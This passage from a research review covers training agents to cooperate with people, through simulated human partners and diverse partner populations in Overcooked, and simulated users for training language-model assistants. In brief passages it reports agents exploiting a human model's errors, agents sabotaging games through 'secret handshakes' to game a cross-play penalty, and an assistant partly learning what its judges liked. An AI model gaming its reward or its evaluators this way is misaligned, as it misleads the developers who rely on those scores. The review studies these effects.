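This gives 0.53 for 10 steps and about 114 for 200 steps. For the 400 timesteps of an Overcooked game, it gives about 303 out of 400, which isn't useful in practice because no team can serve a soup at every timestep. A ten-turn conversation is much shorter, but a simulated user is unlikely to come within 1% of a real one at every turn. The value of lifelike simulated users must therefore be judged by tests with real people, such as Suh and colleagues' study.

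These limits describe the worst case. In Lobel and Parr's example, a single departure leads permanently to a state with no reward. In many tasks, a departure does less harm. For example, a cook who makes an unexpected move can still finish the soup.

A developer usually cares more about how good the trained agent is than about the prediction. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at most twice the limit on the prediction error. The limit is doubled because the model's estimate may be too high for the policy that the agent learns and too low for the best one. In the corridor, the model with 60% is off by 0.3 and *H* is 1, so the agent might lose up to 0.6, but it actually loses nothing. The lemma therefore shows that a close enough likeness is sufficient for a good result, given the right reward and successful training, but not that it is necessary.

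The condition on *e* also has to hold in the situations that the agent's own policy produces in the real environment, because the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the model's errors along that path. Errors in situations that never arise do no harm. But recordings may not cover the situations that a learning agent creates. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the version of the lemma for models built from recordings has an extra term that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the behaviour in the data.

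Training tends to increase that departure. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, warn that an agent trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a human model's errors by moving into situations that are rare when people play together. For example, if a cloned cook steps aside whenever the agent stands in an odd corner, the agent may learn to stand there, even though real people would not step aside.

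### Evidence from Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument with several kinds of agent. Some trained without human data, either by self-play or by population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and modified copies of the best replaced the worst. Another trained by reinforcement learning with a clone, a model trained to imitate human play. They also used the clone itself as a teammate.

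The first test paired each agent with the human proxy held out for testing. The agents from self-play and population-based training scored very well with themselves but struggled to match even the plain clone when they played with the proxy. The agent that had trained with a clone did better than all of them. It still scored lower than an agent that had trained with the proxy itself, and that gap shows how much the inaccuracy of the training model lowered its score.

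In most kitchens, agents that practised with the clone from the beginning let it do the cooking and never learned to play well. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. In the other four kitchens, the successful agent had learned its basic skills with a partner that was nothing like a person, so a human-like partner was not enough even for learning to cook.

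The study also included planners, which search for the best sequence of moves instead of learning a policy by trial and error. Planning was computationally feasible in only two kitchens. A planner that assumed its partner would follow the best joint plan did poorly with the proxy, partly because the proxy moved much more slowly than the planner's model predicted. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did much better. But when the planner used the training clone as its model and was then paired with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

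This failure is striking because the two clones were so similar. It is also partly an artefact of keeping the search manageable. The researchers made both models always take their most likely action, so no random move could end a deadlock. Even so, the failure comes close to Lobel and Parr's worst case, where one wrong prediction eliminates all later rewards.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with a clone scored higher than both agents trained without human data in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over self-play (*p* = 0.01) and over population-based training (*p* < 0.01).

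The result against self-play depends on which games are counted. The researchers excluded 41 games, including many in which people did not try to cook and instead got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (*p* = 0.06), while the advantage over population-based training remains. Excluding them makes sense for measuring cooperation between willing partners. But people do test unfamiliar machines, and a model that imitates two people cooking together does not reproduce that behaviour.

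Results across the kitchens give some support to the idea that training partners are more useful when they behave more like people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played much worse than people, and the agents that trained with them gained little. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the clones were better, and agents trained with them beat agents trained without human data. When paired with people, they also outscored teams of two people. Carroll and colleagues offer this link as speculation, and five kitchens that differ in many other ways cannot confirm it or rule it out.

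The agents differed less when they played with real people, because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving area even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The clones do not learn during a game, so tests that used one as a proxy exaggerated how badly self-play would do with people. An agent that trained with a clone also never learned to benefit from a partner who adapts.

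Training with the clone may have helped simply because the clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposes the agent being trained to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population-based training should also make agents more robust and yet did not help. That is weak evidence, because the population had only three agents, which all learned to play with one another.

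In a later experiment by Strouse and colleagues with 114 people, an agent trained with a model cloned from human play again outscored a self-play agent. It did not score significantly higher than an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, although people preferred the clone-trained agent as a partner. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play, which used no human data, outscored all three. In Overcooked, training with a human model is therefore better than self-play but not necessary for cooperating well with people.

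### Doing more with less human data

Yang and colleagues try to get more out of scarce human data by starting with a neural network that has already learned to cook by self-play, then training it further on recordings of people. They assume that people's behaviour is closer to optimal than to random. An ordinary clone starts with random settings, so it has to learn both how to cook and how people cook from the same few recordings. Their network needs the recordings only to learn how people differ from an expert, such as by being slower.

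One experiment tested the idea across many small kitchens, with a simulated human in place of real players. The simulated human played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and half of the games served as training data. An ordinary clone trained on this data scored zero in all five test kitchens, never delivering a soup when it played with a copy of itself. The clones that began from self-play scored much closer to the simulated human.

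Despite this, all the clones predicted the simulated human's next action almost equally well, as measured by the logarithm of perplexity. This is because the simulated human, like real players, waits on about 55% of timesteps, and the ordinary clone predicted well mostly by giving waiting too high a probability. Perplexity can therefore be a misleading test of training partners.

A separate agent then trained with each clone. The agents that trained with the improved clones had the highest scores with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. The ordinary clone was such a bad model of people that the agent trained with it did worse than the self-play agent, which used no human data. Developers therefore can't assume that human data will help.

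Yang and colleagues also found that self-play did surprisingly well. They suggest that the simulated human's strategy was similar to the self-play agent's and differed mainly in speed. Carroll and colleagues had earlier suggested that an agent trained across many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. The good result for self-play fits that suggestion, but the test had no real players, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to people.

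A language model could reduce the need for recordings further, because it has already learned about human behaviour from text. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested this in a Stag Hunt on a 25-square grid. The model received the distances from each hunter to the stag and the nearest hare, and had to answer "stag" or "hare". The researchers compared its answers in 15 positions with those of 30 ordinary participants and of judges who knew game theory.

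Justus and Baber measured agreement with the expert judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60, Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58, and the human participants scored only 0.07. Justus and Baber treat the models' agreement with the experts as support for using them as human proxies. But it is closer to a fault in a proxy for ordinary players, who hardly agreed with the experts at all. An agent trained with such a proxy would learn to play with partners who choose like game theorists.

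Adding "You are risk averse" or "You are risk seeking" to the instructions moved the models' choices towards the hare or the stag. A developer could use this to create several types of partner with little effort, but would still not know how many real players are of each type, which is the information the agent in the corridor needed. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so variety had to come from changes to the model or its instructions.

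In the final experiment, the models moved a hunter around the grid one step at a time, and Justus and Baber compared the paths with those of 10 people. The paths looked similar, but the comparison was mostly visual, and on such a small grid there are few sensible ways to reach a target. Justus and Baber did not train an agent with their proxies, so their results provide little evidence about whether such an agent would cooperate better with people.

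## Varied partners in place of human-like ones

An agent that has practised with many different partners may learn to recognise a new partner's habits during play and adjust to them. If it does, none of its training partners has to resemble a person, and the developer may not need a model of people. This argument assumes that the training partners together cover the ways people behave, that the agent can recognise its partner's habits in time, and that its mistakes before then do little harm.

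### Ten rounds in the corridor

This can work well in the corridor game. Suppose the agent meets the same person ten times in a row instead of once, and sees which side they choose each time. The payoffs are unchanged, and 90% of people still always keep right while 10% always keep left.

| Agent's rule | Uses human data? | Average reward over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | Yes | 9.0 |
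| Start on a random side, then copy the person's last move | No | 9.5 |
| Start on the right, then copy the person's last move | Yes | 9.9 |

The agent that starts at random loses half a point on average in the first round and nothing after that. It beats the agent that always goes right, even though that agent relies on knowing what most people do. Human data still adds 0.4 points, but only in the first round. That is about 4% of the best possible average score over ten rounds, compared with almost half in the single-round game.

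An agent could learn to copy its partner's choice of side by training with just two kinds of partner, one that always keeps right and one that always keeps left. The two kinds do not have to appear in the same proportions as they do among the public.

Human data helps much more when mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose the first collision ends the game. The agent that starts at random then averages 5.0 and the one that starts on the right averages 9.0, so the data raises the average by 4.0. This version is more like pulling out in front of another car than getting in another cook's way for a few seconds, which is closer to the original game.

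Copying also goes wrong if the person copies too. Suppose people choose their first side as before but then move to whichever side the agent used last. If the two start on different sides, both switch every round and block each other in all ten. The agent that starts at random and then copies averages 5.0 with these people. An agent that always keeps right averages 9.9, because everyone is on the right by the second round. The population of two would not prepare an agent for this, since neither partner ever changes sides.

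In the corridor, the agent can identify its partner's convention from one observation. Having more possible conventions does not necessarily make this harder. Lerer and Peysakhovich's symbol game has 6,840, but the listener can learn the speaker's convention quickly if it finds out after each round which landmark the speaker meant. Once the speaker has named two of the three landmarks, the listener can understand everything that follows, because any new symbol must mean the third. A partner whose behaviour is ambiguous is harder to recognise. For example, a cook who stands still may be waiting for an onion, confused about the rules or away from the keyboard.

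### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, trains a new agent with 32 separately trained partners that have different conventions. It uses three snapshots of each partner, which differ in skill. The middle snapshot is from when the partner reached half of its final score. The partners are frozen and can't learn the new agent's habits, so it has to adjust to theirs.

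Strouse and colleagues tested how much the snapshots mattered by training some agents with fully trained partners only. They also tried varying the partners' neural networks, giving some of them a memory and others none, and making some much larger than others. These are the average numbers of soups that each pair delivered in a game of 540 timesteps:

| Test partner | Full method | Without snapshots | Without snapshots, with varied networks |
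|---|---|---|---|
| Model cloned from people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the snapshots, the agent still had 32 separately trained partners, but it delivered less than half as many soups when paired with the model of people. Varying the partners' networks recovered part of this loss but added nothing when the snapshots were included. Removing the snapshots also significantly lowered scores in the test with 114 people.

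The snapshots may have helped because untrained agents, like people, often stand still. The human participants spent most of their time doing so, while skilled self-play agents seldom do. An agent that trains only with experts therefore gets little practice with a partner who stands in the way, whereas training with the snapshots or the cloned model provides that practice. The success of Fictitious Co-Play is thus good evidence that developers can do without human data, but weaker evidence that likeness to people doesn't matter.

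The human model that Strouse and colleagues used as a training partner was also based on very little data, half of their five recorded games for each kitchen.

### Rewards for being different

Random starting points do not guarantee that agents will turn out differently, so later methods reward agents for being different. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) gives a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the population's choices are spread over the possible actions. But Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that agents can differ in their actions without differing in strategy. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and then do the same job.

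Another approach penalises cross-play. It rewards each agent for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the rest of the population. In the notation used earlier, agent *π* tries to maximise

*R(π, π) − w · R(π, p)*

where *p* is another member of the population and *w* sets the size of the penalty. In the corridor, this pushes one agent to keep right and another to keep left, as the developer wants.

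An agent can also do badly with others by sabotaging the game. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this leads to secret handshakes. For example, a cook might begin each game by stepping left twice. If its partner does the same, it recognises a copy of itself and starts cooking. Otherwise it blocks the pot. This cook scores very well under the formula but is a poor training partner, because few people would try to ruin a game in which they share the points.

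The CoMeDi method tries to prevent sabotage with "mixed play", in which games start from situations that arose in either self-play or cross-play. This makes it harder for an agent to tell from the state of the kitchen whether its partner is a copy of itself. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the resulting partners are still too rigid.

### Partners from a generative model

However varied a population is, it contains a fixed number of partners. Liang and colleagues use a generative model to fill in the gaps between them. Their method, GAMMA, works as follows:

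1. The members of a simulated population play 100,000 games with one another.
2. A neural network called an encoder learns to compress a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers. Another network, the decoder, learns to predict the player's next action from these numbers and the game so far.
3. For each training game, the program draws 16 new numbers at random, and the decoder uses them to play as a new partner.
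4. The agent learns by reinforcement learning with a different partner in every game.

The same model can learn from recorded human games. Because there are few of these, the most successful version starts with simulated players and then uses the human games to adjust the decoder. It also draws its random numbers from around the average for the human games, so most of the partners it produces are somewhat like people.

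Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, the long loop in which cooks can pass onions over the counter. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, has a similar layout but offers tomatoes as well as onions, and a cook who adds the wrong ingredient can spoil the soup. These are the average scores from games of 60 seconds:

| Training partners | Human data? | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
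|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26 | 34 |
| The same, with GAMMA | No | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | No | 57 | 27 |
| The same, with GAMMA | No | 72 | 35 |
| MEP population | No | 76 | 64 |
| The same, with GAMMA | No | 81 | 88 |
| Model cloned from people | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA trained on human games only | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA trained on MEP, adjusted with human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

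In the harder kitchen, the agent that trained with a plain clone beat all three agents that trained directly with simulated populations. It also scored twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Counter Circuit, reversing the 2021 ranking. One likely reason is that each team ran the other side's method on a smaller scale. Liang and colleagues had 15 human games for Counter Circuit, while Strouse and colleagues had five of the same length. But the Fictitious Co-Play population that Liang and colleagues used had 24 partners instead of 96, and their agents trained for 100 million timesteps instead of a billion.

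The results for MEP support the case for variety. With GAMMA and no human data, the MEP agent scored about as well as the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen and far better in the easier one. Adding human games raised its score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, though the 5-point gain is small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, in the corridor, human data adds a little to an agent that can already adapt. In the harder kitchen, even the best agent was not significantly better than the clone-trained one (*p* = 0.43).

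CoMeDi's low score in the harder kitchen shows how a population can miss something people do. Its agents never learned to use tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can leave a pot in a state that neither can fix, and CoMeDi tends not to keep both types in its population. GAMMA could not solve this problem because the games it learned from included no tomato soup.

Some of this study's *p*-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which is not possible if 80 people each played one game with each agent and the test counted each game once. The researchers may have treated several measurements from the same game as independent. If so, the larger gaps in the table are probably still real, but the smaller ones are less certain than they seem.

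Chaudhary and colleagues built on GAMMA with a method called GOAT, which searches for the partners that the agent most needs to practise with. It looks for a high regret, defined as

*regret = R(p, p) − R(π, p)*

for partner *p* and agent *π*. Suppose a partner earns 100 points with a copy of itself but only 20 with the agent. The regret is 80, so the agent has something to learn. A partner who stands in a corner earns nothing even with a copy of itself, so its regret is never above zero and the search passes over it. The search can change the 16 numbers but not the decoder, which has learned only from cooperative games and should therefore not produce saboteurs.

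In a test with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA with MEP in Multi-strategy Counter and about the same in Counter Circuit. GOAT used no human data and beat the agent trained with a cloned model in both kitchens. These results are strong evidence against the claim that Overcooked agents need human-like partners, although this study also reports *p*-values too small for its number of participants. Chaudhary and colleagues did not include the version of GAMMA that uses human games, so their test does not show whether GOAT makes human data unnecessary or would improve with some.

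### Varied kitchens

All these agents learn to cook in one kitchen at a time. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent trains by self-play in a new layout each time. The idea is that an arbitrary convention such as "I take the top pot" stops working when the pots keep moving, so the agent has to learn more general ways of cooperating.

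The first test used a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares. This is close to the corridor, except that each player can see the other coming. When the squares are fixed, ordinary self-play agents learn who goes up and who goes down, then fail with partners who learned the opposite. The agent trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation practised with squares and starting positions that changed every game. With new partners in the original layout, which it had never seen, it scored 0.931, compared with the 0.955 a perfectly adaptable player would get.

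For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They tested their agent with 80 people, 40 in each of two kitchens excluded from its training, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The agent scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in the kitchen where it played. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner partly random and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. E3T had also trained in the test kitchens.

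Although E3T scored more points, people rated the agent from Cross-Environment Cooperation as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest that its tendency to adapt to its partner may have lowered its score when people played badly. A developer who chose by score alone would therefore pick E3T, even though participants might prefer the other agent.

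Self-play across many kitchens is the clearest challenge so far to the idea that an agent needs human-like partners, because the agent trains only with itself. But it doesn't show that partners are unimportant. Jha and colleagues also tested a version of the small game with two pairs of target squares, which doubled the number of good joint strategies from two to four, and the agent's score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404. A population-trained agent scored lower, at 0.251, but neither agent coped well with a modest increase in the number of strategies.

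### Varied kitchens and varied partners

Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's partly random partner to their training across kitchens, but the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They thought the combination probably needed larger networks and more training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports a more successful attempt, called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). Several agents first learn separately by self-play, each across a huge range of generated kitchens. A new agent then trains with six of them, plus earlier snapshots of each, also in constantly changing kitchens. At every step, the new agent must also predict the game's next state, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

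The first test of the method was a foraging task in which two agents move about a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents did well with familiar partners and goal positions but failed when the goals moved. An agent trained by self-play across many goal positions handled new positions but scored lower with a new partner. When the partner and the positions were both new, it earned about half as much as the CECP agent.

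This contrasts with the near-perfect result in Jha and colleagues' small game, and the difference may come from the rules. When two players must reach different squares and start in random places, both can often succeed by going to the nearest one. But when they must reach the same goal, each may be nearest to a different one, so they still need a convention or a way to read each other's intentions.

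Training across a vast number of varied kitchens did not remove conventions from Overcooked either. When the researchers put self-play agents trained this way in a corner of Coordination Ring, each holding an onion, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The same disagreement caused trouble between people and the self-play agent in Carroll and colleagues' study.

The human test had 73 participants, each assigned at random to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, each person played six games of 200 timesteps in random order, one with an agent from each of these methods:

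- CECP.
- Cross-Environment Cooperation.
- Fictitious Co-Play.
- MEP.
- CoMeDi.
- PACE, which rewards an agent for working out what kind of partner it has.

For each method, the program picked one of eight separately trained agents, so one lucky training run could not decide the result. CECP agents had not seen either of the two kitchens in training, yet across both they scored significantly higher with people than the agents from every other method. Participants also rated them more adaptable and less frustrating, and said they got in the way less.

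The researchers also looked for signs that the agent recognises its partner's habits. A simple classifier applied to the agent's internal state identified whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late snapshot more often than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. With people, the classifier's estimate loosely matched their self-reported experience with Overcooked. The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it could put its onion in the nearest pot or finish filling another one. With a skilled partner it usually chose the nearest pot, apparently relying on the partner to help fill it. With a weak partner it was more likely to finish the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

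This supports the assumption that an agent can adapt in time, but only to a partner's skill. The researchers found that the agent's internal state captures a partner's general skill level better than the partner's next action. The agent may therefore have difficulty distinguishing a skilled cook who walks clockwise from one who walks anticlockwise.

The study does not show whether human data helps, because none of the six methods in the human test used any. That test also left out E3T, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation in the earlier test. CECP differs from Cross-Environment Cooperation in both its varied partners and its prediction task. Removing the prediction task lowered CECP's score in cross-play, so part of its advantage with people may come from a better learning method rather than better partners.

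### Partners with human limits

A developer can also give simulated partners a few human characteristics without recording human players. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) proposes partners with human limits on perception and movement. It uses a game in which two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

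The partners' limits come from published measurements of people. A partner sees the game about 80 to 110 milliseconds late, and each command takes roughly another 70 milliseconds to have an effect. After acting, the partner must pause briefly before acting again. It also misses small changes. For most speeds, it notices only changes of at least 7% to 11%, depending on the partner. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays and thresholds and learns to fly within them. The variety therefore comes from differences in human ability instead of random starting points or unfinished training.

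In an informal pilot, 20 people who were new to the game each flew ten landings alone. The researchers compared them with limited and unlimited agents on 22 features of play, using a distance measure that allows for variation within each group. The limited agents were 4.12 from people, and the unlimited agents were 7.41 away. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart, so the limited agents were still easy to tell from people. The limited agents pressed the side thrusters 1.6 times a second, compared with 0.9 for people and 6.1 for the unlimited agents. But the limited agents corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

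An agent that trained with these partners did about as well in cross-play as agents from Fictitious Co-Play and another population method, though no better. Its score rose when it moved from its own type of partner to other types, while theirs fell. The rise may not be a sign of robustness, because Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the limited partners are the hardest for every agent to work with, so almost any other partner would be an improvement.

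Simmons and colleagues were still planning the main test of the proposal, a study in which 100 people would play with agents trained by four methods. It would show whether agents train better with partners that have human limits, and whether cross-play scores predict how well agents do with people.

### Measuring variety

It is hard to say whether a population is varied enough, because there is no natural measure of variety. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each situation in the game, the calculation is

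*variety = H(average policy) − average of H(each policy)*

where *H* is entropy and the average policy takes the mean of all the agents' action probabilities. Suppose one agent always goes left and another always goes right. The average policy is evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each agent has an entropy of 0, so the variety is 1 bit. If both agents choose at random, the average policy is the same, but each agent also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the variety is zero.

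By this measure, CECP had the least varied partners in both of the kitchens where people played:

| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | All five standard kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.309 |
| MEP | 0.409 | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.493 | 0.429 |

The agent with the least varied partners therefore did best with people. The researchers point out that CECP does better on another measure, the difference between the two most similar partners in any of the five kitchens. But in the two kitchens from the human test, it comes last on that measure too. Neither measure includes variety from changing kitchens, which may explain some of CECP's success. Both measures also give every difference in behaviour equal weight. A difference helps an agent only if the agent needs to respond differently to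 it, and a developer has to know something about people to tell which human differences those are.

The evidence also comes from games with very few actions. An Overcooked player has six choices at each timestep, which allows about 60 million sequences of ten moves, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Most of those word sequences are nonsense, but an enormous number still make sense. Strouse and colleagues warned that their method might need an unrealistically large population even for more complex games.

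Partners made without human data are also a problem when the task involves language. An untrained cook stands about and wanders, as a confused player might, but an untrained language model produces random text that no user would write. Self-play does not solve this, because agents that invent a language together have no reason to invent English. Training with a population of such agents might teach an assistant to pick up new codes quickly, but not what a customer means by "the usual". Simulated users therefore have to start from human text, and any variety among them has to be in how people write and what they want.

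## Simulated users for training language-model assistants

Developers train an assistant with a simulated user in much the same way as they train a cooking agent with a simulated cook. A conversation has no built-in score like the 20 points for a soup, though, so the developer also needs a judge. Suh and colleagues used this procedure:

1. A language model reads a real conversation from WildChat and summarises what the user was trying to achieve, such as turning a website into a PDF. The summary becomes the simulated user's aim.
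2. The simulated user and the assistant exchange up to five messages each. The simulated user's instructions contain the aim, but the assistant sees only the conversation.
3. Two other language models act as judges. They read the aim and the whole conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The average is the assistant's reward.
4. The assistant holds five conversations with the same aim. Training makes its replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely and its replies in the lower-scoring ones less likely.

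One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took about three days on eight graphics processors.

The simulated user's aim is hidden because real users seldom explain everything they want at the start. The assistant has to decide whether to ask, and whether asking is worthwhile depends on how the user reacts. Suppose a request is equally likely to mean two different things. Guessing scores 10 if the assistant is right and 2 if it is wrong, an average of 6. Asking scores 9 if the user answers and 3 if the user loses patience. With a simulated user who always answers, asking always scores 9, so the assistant learns to ask every time. If only 40% of real users answer, asking averages 5.4, and guessing would be better. The simulated user may therefore sound natural but still teach the assistant the wrong habit because its reactions are too predictable.

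### Four simulated users compared

Suh and colleagues built four simulated users from the same language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Three were role-playing users: the basic one, one given a real user's opening message, and one given both a real opening message and a randomly drawn manner. The fourth was fine-tuned on WildChat and also began with a real message. They then used each simulated user to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant.

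The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of training. Each assistant wrote the last reply in each conversation. Three language models then checked the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. None of the three had served as a judge in training.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the initial assistant |
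|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-playing user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing user with real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied manners | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Assistants got better with each more realistic simulated user they were trained with, and the ranking was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the best assistant trained with a role-playing user in 58.5% of comparisons.

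The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met about 13 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10 more in editing, than the one trained with the basic role-playing user. There was no significant difference in maths and coding. These tasks tend to have a correct answer, and finding it depends more on the assistant's ability to solve the problem than on how it deals with the user.

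Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and worked with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. At each of at least five turns, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. With ties counted as half a win, these were the results:

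| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-playing user vs initial | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs initial | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with basic role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing user made no detectable difference to people. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and natural, though some found it long-winded when they wanted something brief.

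This is good evidence that a basic role-playing user can be a poor training partner, but weaker evidence that the simulated user has to be fine-tuned. The people in the study never interacted with the assistants trained with the two better role-playing users. The basic and fine-tuned users also differ in their opening messages as well as their later ones, and on WildBench a real opening message alone accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between them.

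### Tests with other simulated users

The researchers also paired every assistant with every simulated user, including a second fine-tuned user that took no part in training. It had learned from later conversations, most of them with newer versions of ChatGPT. The scores, out of 100, come from the same two judges that gave the rewards in training:

| Simulated user in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real opening | Trained with varied manners | Trained with fine-tuned user |
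|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Varied manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user has the highest score in every row, even with role-playing users it had not trained with. The assistant trained with basic role-play matches it only when tested with its training partner, and scores almost 10 points lower with either fine-tuned user. Testing only with the training partner, as most earlier studies did, would not have revealed this gap.

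The scores are less reliable than the ranking. Training with basic role-play still raised the assistant's score with the fine-tuned users by 12 points, but people did not prefer the trained assistant. It had probably learned, in part, what the judges liked.

The gap also grew as conversations went on. With the fine-tuned user, every assistant tested scored lower in later turns, but scores fell faster for an assistant trained with a role-playing user. When the same assistant talked to that role-playing user, its scores stayed roughly level, and the user's messages remained orderly and cooperative.

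### What makes the fine-tuned user useful

Using a larger model for the simulated user improved the trained assistant more when the user was fine-tuned than when it was role-playing. Assistants trained with fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench's requirements. With role-playing users that had varied manners and were based on a newer family of models, the figures were 57.5% at 14 billion parameters and 59.2% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from size for role-playing users, but there may be a small one, since the assistant trained with the larger user won 53.3% (±2.7 points) of direct comparisons with the other. For fine-tuned users, the same increase in size gave a win rate of 56.8%. Larger fine-tuned users also had lower perplexity on real users' messages.

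Other measures of likeness were less informative. Suh and colleagues compared nine of them with the WildBench results. Simulated users that matched people in message length, message meaning and when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's use of capital letters or average word length did not help. The role-playing users almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them faced little penalty for being tedious. These patterns are only suggestive, because the comparison included only a handful of simulated users.

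Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to real WildChat conversations, and the usual judges scored each reply. On WildBench it met 61.0% of the requirements, nearly matching the 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, and it beat every assistant trained with role-play. Much of the benefit of human-like partners may therefore come from practising on what real people write, whether or not a partner responds.

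This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained this way. This fits the earlier example about asking questions, since a question is rewarded only in a later turn. But the gap is small, and the study with people did not include the assistant trained without a simulated user.

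All of these assistants were small, and all the conversations were in English. A larger assistant may already handle vague or impatient users well, in which case it would benefit less from training with a realistic simulated user. The human study also covered only writing, where WildBench had shown some of the largest gains.

### A role-playing user that did help

An earlier project had reported much better results with role-playing users. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to help with documents, code and maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user. The system scores a whole conversation as follows:

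*score = task result − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity*

The task result might be how closely a finished document matches a reference, or whether a program passes its tests. Length is measured in tokens, and *λ* sets the penalty for making the user read and write more. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

The method scores each reply by simulating three continuations of the conversation, each up to two turns long, and averaging their scores. A clarifying question can therefore earn credit for the better answer it leads to. In one example, the assistant could either write a program immediately, including steps the user had not asked for, or first ask what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the program higher, but the question received a much higher reward based on the simulated continuations.

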